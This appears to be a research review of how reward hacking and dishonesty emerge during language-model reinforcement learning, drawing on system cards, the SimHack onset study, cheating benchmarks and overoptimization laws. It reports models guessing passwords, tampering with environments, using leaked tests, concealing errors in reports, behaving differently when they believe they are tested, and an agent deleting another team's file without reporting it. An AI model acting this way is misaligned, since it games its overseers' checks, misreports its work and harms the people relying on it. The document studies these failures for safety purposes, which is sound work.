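The cube example is stronger evidence of dishonesty than a wrong answer would be, because the reply misrepresents how the model reached its conclusion. But the review covered only the final phase, so it can't show whether training made such replies more common.

The autoencoder's descriptions of Opus 5's activations also showed reasoning about graders. The examples came from an early checkpoint and from transcripts Anthropic had already flagged as concerning, so they don't show how often this happens. In an expense audit, the model noticed that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and mention the overlap, but the descriptions of its activations refer to a lenient grader who probably won't care. The final report gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap.

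### A flat curve for Mythos 5.1

The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 does include a measurement across training, but of a different quantity, the share of transcripts in which the model wrote about a grader that the prompt hadn't mentioned. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read full transcripts and mark these cases. In the longer agentic coding episodes, the model already did this in most transcripts at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate then stayed roughly constant.

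The researchers plotted short and long episodes separately because long ones contain much more talk of graders and the mix of lengths shifted during training. This is a sensible way to check whether the model's tendency changed, but the overall rate of such talk could change while both curves stay flat. For example, if 20% of short episodes and 60% of long ones mentioned a grader, the overall rate would rise from 32% to 48% as long episodes grew from 30% to 70% of the total.

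The rise in the June card did not reappear here, but the two results don't contradict each other, because one concerns the model's internal representations and the other its written output. They also come from different models and sets of environments. The rate here started above half, which left less room for it to grow and suggests that the model acquired much of the habit before reinforcement learning began. One possible source is the text generated by other models that Anthropic includes in its training data, though the card doesn't test this.

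The rate was lower in environments meant to teach alignment or helpful, honest and harmless behavior, at about 5% at the end of training. Anthropic considers awareness of graders more worrying in these environments because it could undermine oversight.

### Cheating in production training

The same card reports that, across a large family of coding environments, about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes earned reward by taking answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. This rate stayed roughly stable throughout training. Earlier Claude models' rates were between 0.12% and 0.44%. Attempts were far more common. On the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent comparison models, the classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of each model's episodes.

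These figures help explain why ordinary training need not reproduce MacDiarmid and colleagues' result. Their model cheated almost all the time, while Mythos 5.1 was rewarded for cheating in about one in 1,700 coding episodes. At that rate, a million episodes would still include about 600 in which cheating was rewarded.

Computer-use training was less well controlled. Some tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for guessing common ones such as "admin123" or, in more extreme cases, for creating new access keys. Anthropic noticed this relatively early in the run. It then built a test from environments without the flaw, and Mythos 5.1 tried to guess a password in every attempt. In about 20% of attempts, it also tampered with the environment in more serious ways.

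This looks like a natural version of the 2025 experiment, in which a rewarded exploit spreads to new tasks. But every production Claude model in the comparison also guessed passwords every time, so the test can't show how much this run contributed. Also, Anthropic found that the behavior spread to other computer tasks, which is a much smaller change than going from cheating on tests to sabotaging research.

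An audit found that about half of the computer-use environments either encouraged hacking or left a way to do it. Anthropic had checked them with older models that couldn't find the exploits, and had not rechecked them. It removed the affected environments from future runs, but not from the run that produced Mythos 5.1. In a separate assessment of incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic said that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. The computer-use case shows one reason, since a newer model can find and be rewarded for using exploits that an older one missed.

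Mythos 5.1 cheated less, but it wasn't more honest on every measure. In 0.18% of training episodes on a shared set of environments, its final report contradicted what it had done, compared with 0.59% for Opus 4.6. Yet on the MASK benchmark, it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed system prompts that asked for claims it recognized as false but judged to be low-harm, such as that the moon landing was faked. In another test, 70.1% of the time it used a leaked solution without telling the user.

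### Fable 5.2 and the belief that it is in a test

The available figures for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 compare finished models. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the new system card reports that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures cover awareness of tests in general rather than of graders in training, and they don't show whether the awareness made the model's behavior better or worse.

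An outside experiment suggests that Fable 5.2 responds more strongly than Fable 5.1 to being told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an environment designed to tempt models into taking a shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

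If the result holds up, a low cheating rate in an obvious test would be weaker evidence about Fable 5.2 than about earlier models. But the result comes from a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line might also have worked as a hint to behave well, whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

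## When cheating begins across many training recipes

Most of the curves so far come from one run or a handful, so they can't show how much the timing of a change depends on the training recipe. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied this for cheating on programming problems in *SimHack*. They trained small models 325 times using 33 recipes, labeled more than 19.3 million outputs, and recorded when cheating took over in each run. Cheating differs from lying, but its timing matters for honesty because the model that learned to cheat in Anthropic's 2025 experiment also began to hide its goals.

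A recipe consists of the starting model, the training problems and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of attempts at each problem.

### Two loopholes

The models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. Each step normally used 16 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 256 outputs. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the full set of tests or a weaker check that the model could fool, so a successful cheat earned the same reward as an honest solution.

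The weaker check took two forms:

- In the "overwrite" version, the prompt says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but doesn't show it. The model can write its own run_tests() that accepts anything, and the check then runs that function. This version accounts for 305 of the runs.
- In the "lazy" version, the prompt shows a few examples and asks for the most minimalist code, and the check runs only those examples. One program for counting the ways to color a grid returned fixed answers for three grid sizes and 0 for every other size.

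### How much the date varies

Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step where at least half of the sampled outputs cheat. If a run never reaches that threshold, they record its last step.

Runs of the same recipe with different random seeds can reach onset at quite different times. The researchers took ten runs of each of eight recipes, repeatedly split each set of ten into two groups of five, and compared the groups' median onsets. The medians differed by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for a recipe that left the most frequently hacked problems until last.

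The recipe also affects when cheating begins. In one comparison, changing only the order of the problems nearly doubled the average onset. But with five runs per recipe, the variation between seeds partly hides such differences. When the eight recipes were ranked by onset separately for two groups of runs, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order.

### Why the starting rate doesn't settle the date

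In these runs, a model that cheated more before training sometimes took much longer to reach onset than one that cheated less, although earlier work had found the initial cheating rate informative. The same starting model could also reach onset early or late depending on the recipe.

One reason is that GRPO scores attempts at the same problem against each other, here by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem compile and one cheats successfully. If the other 15 fail, the cheat gets a weight of about 3.9 in the update. If eight of the others solve the problem honestly, its weight is only about 0.9. A model that rarely cheats but also rarely finds honest solutions can therefore learn to cheat faster than one that does both more often.

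Luck also plays a part, because training can reinforce a cheat only after some attempt happens to contain one.

### Simulating a run before it happens

SimHack is a small statistical model that tracks how often a language model would solve each problem, cheat on it or do something else. It forecasts onset in five steps:

1. The researchers carry out a few inexpensive reference runs and label every output as correct, hacking or other.
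2. They fit the simulator to these runs, so that it captures how each kind of output on one problem changes later behavior on all the problems.
3. They sample the untrained target model many times on each problem to estimate its starting rates.
4. The simulator follows the planned recipe. At each step it takes the scheduled problems, draws outputs at random from the current rates, and updates the rates.
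5. It repeats the whole simulation 100 times, which gives a distribution of onset dates.

The simulator works in log-odds. For each problem, it keeps one offset for correct solutions and another for cheating, both measured against the "other" category and both starting at zero. Leaving out some smoothing between steps, the update is

new Δ = Δ + ρ × (A × Δ + b),

where Δ is the offset and ρ follows the learning rate. A strengthens or weakens the change so far, and b adds a new push. Both depend on the outputs drawn for every problem in the batch, so a cheat on one problem can make cheating more likely on another.

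Suppose a model starts by solving a problem 20% of the time, cheating 1% of the time and failing otherwise. If only the offset for cheating changes, the cheating rate grows as follows:

| Offset for cheating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that cheat | 1% | 3% | 7% | 17% | 36% | 60% |

Cheating is negligible at first and then becomes dominant, even though its offset rises steadily. But if training has also raised the offset for correct solutions to 3, a cheating offset of 5 produces a cheating rate of only 24%. When cheating begins therefore depends on how quickly the model learns to solve problems as well as on how quickly it learns to cheat.

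### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with one random problem order. They then forecast when cheating would begin under eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model. The table compares the error in the simulator's median onset with the error in an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe.

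| Recipe for the larger model | Simulator's error | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same order as the reference runs | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Another random order | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Most-hacked problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most-hacked problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 attempts per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 attempts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
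| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The simulator also ranked the recipes well, with a correlation of 0.85 between forecast and actual onset. In further tests that changed only model size, problem order, number of attempts or learning rate, it usually predicted the direction of the shift correctly but didn't always match the real curves.

The table probably shows zeros because most runs at the lower learning rate never reached onset, so the forecast and the actual median both equaled the length of the run. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

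The comparison with real runs also makes the simulator look better than it is. Both groups of five come from the same ten runs, so when one group happens to reach onset early, the other tends to reach it late. This inflates the real runs' error to about twice that of a forecast that hit the middle of all ten. The simulator's average error of 11.3% is still impressive, because it is close to the error of such a forecast.

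A developer who wants to stop training before cheating takes over may find an earlier estimate more useful than the median. The researchers also forecast the step by which a fifth of runs would have reached onset, and scored the forecasts with a loss that penalizes overestimates more heavily than underestimates. The simulator's forecasts were barely better than those from five real runs (a loss of 0.079 against 0.083).

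Forecasting also takes compute. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model at about 49 hours each. But estimating the larger model's starting rates took 1,024 attempts at each of 992 problems, or about a million outputs. About 20 ordinary training runs generate that many, though sampling without training takes less compute. The method therefore makes most sense for a developer who wants to compare many recipes for the same model.

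### Problem order and attempts per problem

Developers often train on easy problems first, but in these runs cheating began earlier with that order than with many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, where honest solutions are rare and offer little competition to cheats. This is the situation in which a cheat gets a weight of 3.9 instead of 0.9.

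The researchers then designed new orders for the training problems by hand to delay cheating, used the simulator to choose four of them, and trained real models on each. Cheating began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders. The share of correct, honest solutions, measured before cheating began, was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The forecasts were useful, but a developer who already trains in random order might gain less, because one of the four ordinary orders put the most-hacked problems first.

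More attempts per problem also made cheating begin earlier. If one output in a thousand cheats, a step with 256 outputs has a 23% chance of including at least one cheat, and a step with 1,024 has a 64% chance. However, onset is counted in steps, and a step with 64 attempts per problem uses four times as many outputs as one with 16, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from fitting more training into each step. Comparing onset by total outputs would help show how much.

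The simulator can also estimate which problems contribute most to the spread of cheating to other problems. The grid-coloring problem ranked first in the lazy version. Such blatant hard-coding eventually dominated, although at the start it was much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples. A developer who inspected only the most frequent failures would therefore have focused on those programs instead of the hard-coding. The ranking is only an estimate, and retraining without the top-ranked problems would test it directly.

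### Longer runs and undetected cheating

The simulator wasn't used to forecast any run much longer than the reference runs. In the overwrite version, runs averaged about 239 steps for the smaller model and 193 for the larger one, or roughly three to four passes through the problems. In the lazy version, the averages were 360 and 400. The simulator carried over to a model nearly seven times as large, but it hasn't been tested on a run several times as long. If a new kind of cheating appeared only after thousands of steps, the reference runs would contain no examples of it to base a forecast on.

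SimHack also needs separate reference runs for each loophole. The researchers fitted the lazy forecasts to lazy runs, so the results don't show that SimHack could predict when a cheat nobody has seen would begin.

"Detectable" hacking means cheating that the researchers' rules recognize. In the lazy version, a program counts as a hack only if it passes every visible example and fails every other test. A program that memorizes the examples but passes one hidden test is classed as "other". This keeps honest but faulty solutions out of the count but misses some real cheats. The overwrite rule counts a correct program as a hack if the model's own tests are weaker than the full set, so it may wrongly include a model that wrote a few simple tests in good faith.

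Up to half the outputs can be cheats before a run reaches the threshold, so a late onset doesn't mean the run was honest. The labels also cover only the code. The researchers switched off the models' private reasoning and didn't ask whether a model would admit to cheating.

### Cheating rates of finished models

Current products differ at least as much as these small models did. The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often each of 20 models cheated as an agent on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

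| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be noise.

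The drop from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5 doesn't show what longer training would have done to Opus 5, and the same is true of the drop from Gemini 3.8 Flash to the Gemini 4 models. These are finished products, and between versions a developer may have closed loopholes, changed the data or added safety training.

Developers also choose which checkpoint to release. If they see cheating take over, they can stop training, repair the tasks or start again. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs might have trained on tasks with few loopholes, stopped training well before cheating began, or learned to cheat and then been trained not to. The curves of cheating over training would look very different in these cases, but the final score could be the same.

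A finished model's cheating rate can vary without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. That difference is about as large as the one between the best and worst models in Gray Swan's table.

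## What a short run can say about a longer one

Most of the runs described so far lasted between a few dozen and a few thousand steps. A developer who trains for much longer needs to know whether good results at the end of a short run will last. Researchers have forecast reward successfully for runs two to three times as long as the part they measured. Honesty is harder to forecast, and a short run without any deception is weak evidence that a run ten times as long will also have none.

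### Three curves that start alike

A measurement can level off, rise and then fall, or stay steady for a long time and then jump. Accuracy leveled off in DeepMind's debate runs, but rose and then collapsed in most models that rewarded themselves. Cheating often follows the third pattern.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that early test scores may not reveal whether a model will keep improving or level off. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B on mathematics and another on mathematics and programming, then fitted two formulas to the test scores up to step 200. One formula rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, and the other bends toward a ceiling. Over those 200 steps, the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When they continued training to step 350, the mathematics model stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while the model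 also trained on programming leveled off.

A fall can be just as hard to predict from a short run. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on tests with known loopholes. Its pass rate on the full tests rose to 0.49 near step 100, so a run that stopped there would have shown steady improvement. The rate then fell to 0.12, while the pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 0.86.

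### The overoptimization law

In 2022, Gao and colleagues found a formula for the curve that rises and then falls. As in the later simulation of iterated RLHF, a large "gold" reward model stood in for people, and the policies trained against smaller reward models. Let d be the square root of the KL distance from the starting model. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

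where α sets how fast the score rises at first and β how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. The formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

With α = 1 and β = 0.3, for example, the score is still rising at d = 5, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), or about 10.3, and is back to zero at d = e^(α/β), or about 28. The table compares this curve with two invented ones. The leveling curve is 4.47d/(d + 3.65). The jumping curve matches the leveling curve until d = 15, when the model finds an exploit and the score drops to 0.5.

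| d | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises, then falls | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Levels off | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Jumps late | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Between d = 1 and d = 5 the curves never differ by more than 0.04, a difference that ordinary measurement noise would hide. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If such a run reached d = 5 at step 500, it would peak near step 1,030 and lose all its gains by about step 2,800.

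Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if long answers were better in that data, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores even when extra length no longer improves the answer. In the simplest case, noise alone in the reward model would slow the rise in the gold score but not reverse it.

The researchers also tested the law as a forecast. For best-of-n sampling, they chose a slightly different formula, d(α − βd), after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held at 60,000. They made this prediction in advance, but sampling 60 times as many answers only raised d from about 2.4 to 3.2.

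The law gives some reason for optimism about long runs if developers keep renewing the reward model. Splitting a run into k rounds of equal distance puts the predicted peak k times as far out, so four rounds would move it from 10.3 to about 41. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested over several rounds.

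"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warned that its law might break down once models could actively manipulate the reward model, though it considered the models of 2022 too weak to do that. The warning matters more now because the lone model in the DeepMind experiment filled its solutions with commentary written as if by the judge.

### What later work adds

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits training with DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4-judged win rates as the true score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

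Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a limit set by the amount of preference data. If K is the KL distance and M the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K)).

At first the gain grows with √K, as in the early part of the older law. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization brings no more real improvement and may make things worse. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, the range tested, raises √(log M) by only about 40%, so adding data makes room for longer optimization very slowly.

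The formula fitted the peak scores well for reward models of three sizes. However, the researchers tested it by selecting or reweighting answers from a fixed model, and they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

None of these studies tests the law on honesty. Their "true" score is either a gold reward model's rating or GPT-4's preference, and a persuasive falsehood could raise either. Honesty also may not follow a single curve. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) collects findings that misbehavior rises with model size in some cases and falls in others. In one family of image models, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised visual sycophancy from 72.4% to 95.3%, while reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%.

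### When a test finds nothing

Suppose researchers run 3,000 independent episodes with one checkpoint and find no deceptive act. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%. They can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. For n clean episodes, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n. A model with a rate of 0.1% would still deceive about 1,000 times in a million episodes.

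The bound depends on how the researchers ran the test:

- If they can detect only half of all deceptive acts, the bound doubles to 0.2%.
- If the episodes are 100 repeats of each of 30 scenarios, and the model always acts the same way within a scenario, there are really only 30 observations. The bound rises to about 10%.
- If users' requests differ from the test prompts, the bound may not apply to real use.

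The result also applies only to that checkpoint. A model 1,000 steps later has different weights, and we can't use the result to bound its behavior without assuming something about how fast behavior changes.

If the hazard is constant, every step carries the same chance h that deception will take hold. The chance that five runs of 8,000 steps all stay clean is then e^(−40,000h), which is 5% when h is about 0.000075. At that hazard, deception has a 99.9% chance of taking hold within 100,000 steps, so five clean runs are compatible with near-certain failure in a longer run. Even a hazard low enough to produce five clean runs half the time gives an 82% chance of deception within 100,000 steps.

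Under the same assumption, it would take about 730 clean runs of 8,000 steps to lower the upper limit on the 100,000-step risk to 5%. Fifty-nine clean runs of the full 100,000 steps would support that limit without any assumption about the hazard, but few developers could afford either set of runs.

The hazard probably isn't constant. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics against AI judges that accept some worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace. Before training, they estimated each worthless answer's "exposure", which is how many times per step the model would write it and the judge would accept it. In all 12 of the main runs where the model learned to exploit a judge, the exploit with the highest exposure took hold first. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time before an exploit took hold.

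Each of these exploits took hold after it had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. The risk of an exploit taking hold was therefore very low at first and rose as rewards accumulated, so a clean early period is even less reassuring than the constant-hazard calculation suggests.

The researchers got these results within 300 steps only by first teaching the model to write the worthless answers. The original model wrote them only 19 times in 174,760 responses, an exposure of at most 0.03 per step, and it learned no exploit in 300 steps. If it also needed 234 to 804 rewards, it would start exploiting after roughly 8,000 to 27,000 steps at that exposure. This extrapolation is speculative, because rewards that rare might have no lasting effect, or the rate might rise as training reinforced the behavior. But the absence of an exploit in the first 300 steps doesn't rule out one appearing later.

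A bound may also fail if the training recipe changes. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, exploits took hold only on hard problems, where few honest answers competed with them for reward. Five runs without exploits on easy problems would therefore be little evidence about a run that moves on to hard ones. Deng and colleagues also found that onset depends on the whole recipe.

Other assumptions would tighten the bounds. A clean early period would be stronger evidence about the rest of the run if developers had good reason to think that the hazard falls over time, for instance because they had fixed every loophole the model could reach. But that belief is hard to justify without already having a long run.

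### How long large runs are

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps, using 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They give a similar compute figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, and report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. These figures date from 2025 or earlier, so the largest runs today are probably bigger.

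By comparison, each run of the larger model in SimHack took about 49 GPU-hours, around one two-thousandth as much, though the ratio is approximate because the chips differ. ProRL, a 2025 project known for its long training, ran for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours.

Runs with similar step counts can differ greatly in how many answers the model produces. Lyu and colleagues' runs produced 256 answers per step, or 76,800 in 300 steps. Cheng and colleagues' produced 8,192 per step, or about 1.6 million in 200 steps, which gave the model about 21 times as many chances to find an exploit in fewer steps.

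In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) argues that the budget changes which problems a developer meets first. If so, the failures seen in academic runs may be a biased as well as a small sample of those that occur in large runs.

### Forecasting reward

Khatri and colleagues showed that developers can forecast reward in long runs. They modeled the pass rate R after an amount of compute C as

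R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 0.2 with a ceiling of 0.6, a C_mid of 10,000 GPU-hours and B = 1, its pass rate is 0.4 after 10,000 GPU-hours, 0.5 after 30,000 and 0.56 after 90,000.

The researchers fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and performance over the next 50,000 closely followed the prediction. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted performance up to 45,000. These results are strong evidence that reward can be predictable over a long run.

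The success has limits that matter for honesty. A program checked the answers, so a high reward nearly always meant a correct answer. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Predictions were reliable for stable recipes, but some recipes became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours. The formula also can't describe a rise followed by a fall, because it always goes up when its ceiling is above its starting point.

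Even in these runs, reward could keep rising after broader ability had stopped improving. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stagnated early, while the pass rate on problems similar to the training ones kept improving.

### Why honesty is harder to predict

Training directly optimizes reward, and developers can average it over thousands of similar problems. Honesty usually changes as a side effect, so it is more like performance on a subject outside the training data. Cheng and colleagues' forecasts were reliable in mathematics but brittle in programming and planning. The same mathematics training also shifted Qwen and Gemma models' scores in opposite directions on many other tests, so even a well-measured trend in one model may not apply to another.

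A judge can also fall behind the model it scores. In Beigi and colleagues' run, the pass rate on the flawed tests kept rising as real performance collapsed, so an accurate forecast of the reward would not have revealed the failure. Verma mentions a run in which reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Which exploit a model finds depends partly on chance, and finding one can change which exploit succeeds next. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues had taught the model only two exploits, and the one with lower exposure before training was easier to get past the judge. In three of these runs, the easier exploit replaced the one the model had used first, taking hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after it. Exposure predicted the first exploit in these runs but not the takeover. The longer a run is, the more its outcome depends on such later changes.

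A model can keep doing the same thing while its understanding of what it is doing changes. In an example from Beigi and colleagues, the model is supposed to sort a list but submits an object that compares as equal to anything. At step 40 the model thinks this is a correct solution. At step 80 it is unsure. At step 140 it states that it isn't solving the problem but that the tests will accept the answer. A forecast of how often the model cheats would miss this change from a mistake to something closer to deception.

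Finally, a test can stop measuring honesty once a model recognizes it. A flat curve could mean that the model is as honest as before, or that it has become less honest in general and better at spotting tests. A model that behaves well may also still be able to cheat. When Beigi and colleagues switched to a reward that the model couldn't exploit, visible cheating fell, but the model could still explain how to cheat. Cheating returned quickly when they restored the flawed reward.

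### The policy cliff

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect abrupt changes. Suppose an honest report earns a reward of 0.700 and an embellished one earns 0.699. The best policy is to write the honest report every time. If a small change in the grader raises the reward for the embellished report to 0.701, the best policy switches to embellishing every time. The highest available reward rises by only 0.001, so the switch would barely show on a reward curve.

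Xu proves that the best policy changes smoothly with the reward as long as every situation has a single best action. If two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in reward can switch the best policy from one to the other. Ties are common under outcome rewards, since an honest derivation and an invented one earn the same reward if they end in the same correct answer.

The cliff becomes a slope if training also rewards variety in the model's outputs, a technique called entropy regularization. With a regularization strength of τ, the best policy in the example above chooses the honest report with probability

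1 / (1 + e^(−gap/τ)),

where the gap is the honest report's reward minus the embellished one's. With τ = 0.01, moving the gap from +0.001 to −0.001 lowers the share of honest reports only from 52.5% to 47.5%. With τ = 0.0001, the share falls from 99.995% to 0.005%, which is a cliff for practical purposes. The smoother policy also has a cost, because it writes an embellished report almost half the time even when honesty pays slightly more.

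The argument compares the best policies for two different rewards, so it doesn't show that a single run with a fixed reward will change suddenly. Training starts from a particular model, moves in small steps and may never reach the best policy. A model that starts with a strong habit of honest reporting could keep it for a long time, even if embellishing gets a slightly higher reward. The argument is more relevant when developers replace the judge or adjust the reward partway through training.

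Xu's experimental evidence is suggestive. Slightly changing one of the three reward models used to train a 72-billion-parameter model led to quite different scores on safety tests, and so did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts. But each version was trained only once, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs. Xu also cites experiments on data mixtures, but acknowledges that they don't prove the theory because nobody knows how much the mixtures changed the effective reward.

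### The case for extrapolating

Developers can keep measuring honesty as they train, forecast only as far as the next checkpoint, and go back to an earlier one if something goes wrong. They therefore rarely have to predict a model's behavior at step 100,000 from its behavior at step 8,000. This avoids most of the statistical problem of predicting when a change will begin, provided the measurements remain valid and no change happens faster than the developers check.

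Forecasts also improve when researchers understand what causes a failure. Lyu and colleagues used their main runs to predict when exploits would take hold in ten further runs. In the nine where the predicted exploit came first, it took hold within the period they had specified in advance. A developer who knows which loopholes exist can forecast more accurately than by assuming a constant hazard, but this doesn't help with loopholes nobody has found.

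Some warning signs appear before cheating becomes common. Beigi and colleagues asked checkpoints whether given programs were correct, whether the flawed tests would accept them, and why. The answers predicted later cheating even when the model still rarely cheated. Such questions could help researchers predict further ahead from a short run, as long as the model answers them candidly.

Surprises may also become less common later in a run. Cheng and colleagues found that the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after mathematics training, and a model that tries fewer strategies has fewer chances to discover an exploit. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that did not appear in 16 sampled answers from the original model to the same question. Some of those strategies may have been rare before training rather than new, but training can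 begin reinforcing an exploit even if the model uses it only rarely.

The plateaus in debate accuracy and in the faithfulness of written reasoning are therefore useful evidence about the near future of similar runs. But the successful reward forecasts reached only two to three times the measured range, and going from 8,000 steps to 100,000 is a factor of 12.5. Even over short distances, checks have to be frequent enough to catch a fast failure. In Beigi and colleagues' run, cheating rose to about 65% over the last sixty steps, so a developer who tested every hundred steps could have missed the rise.
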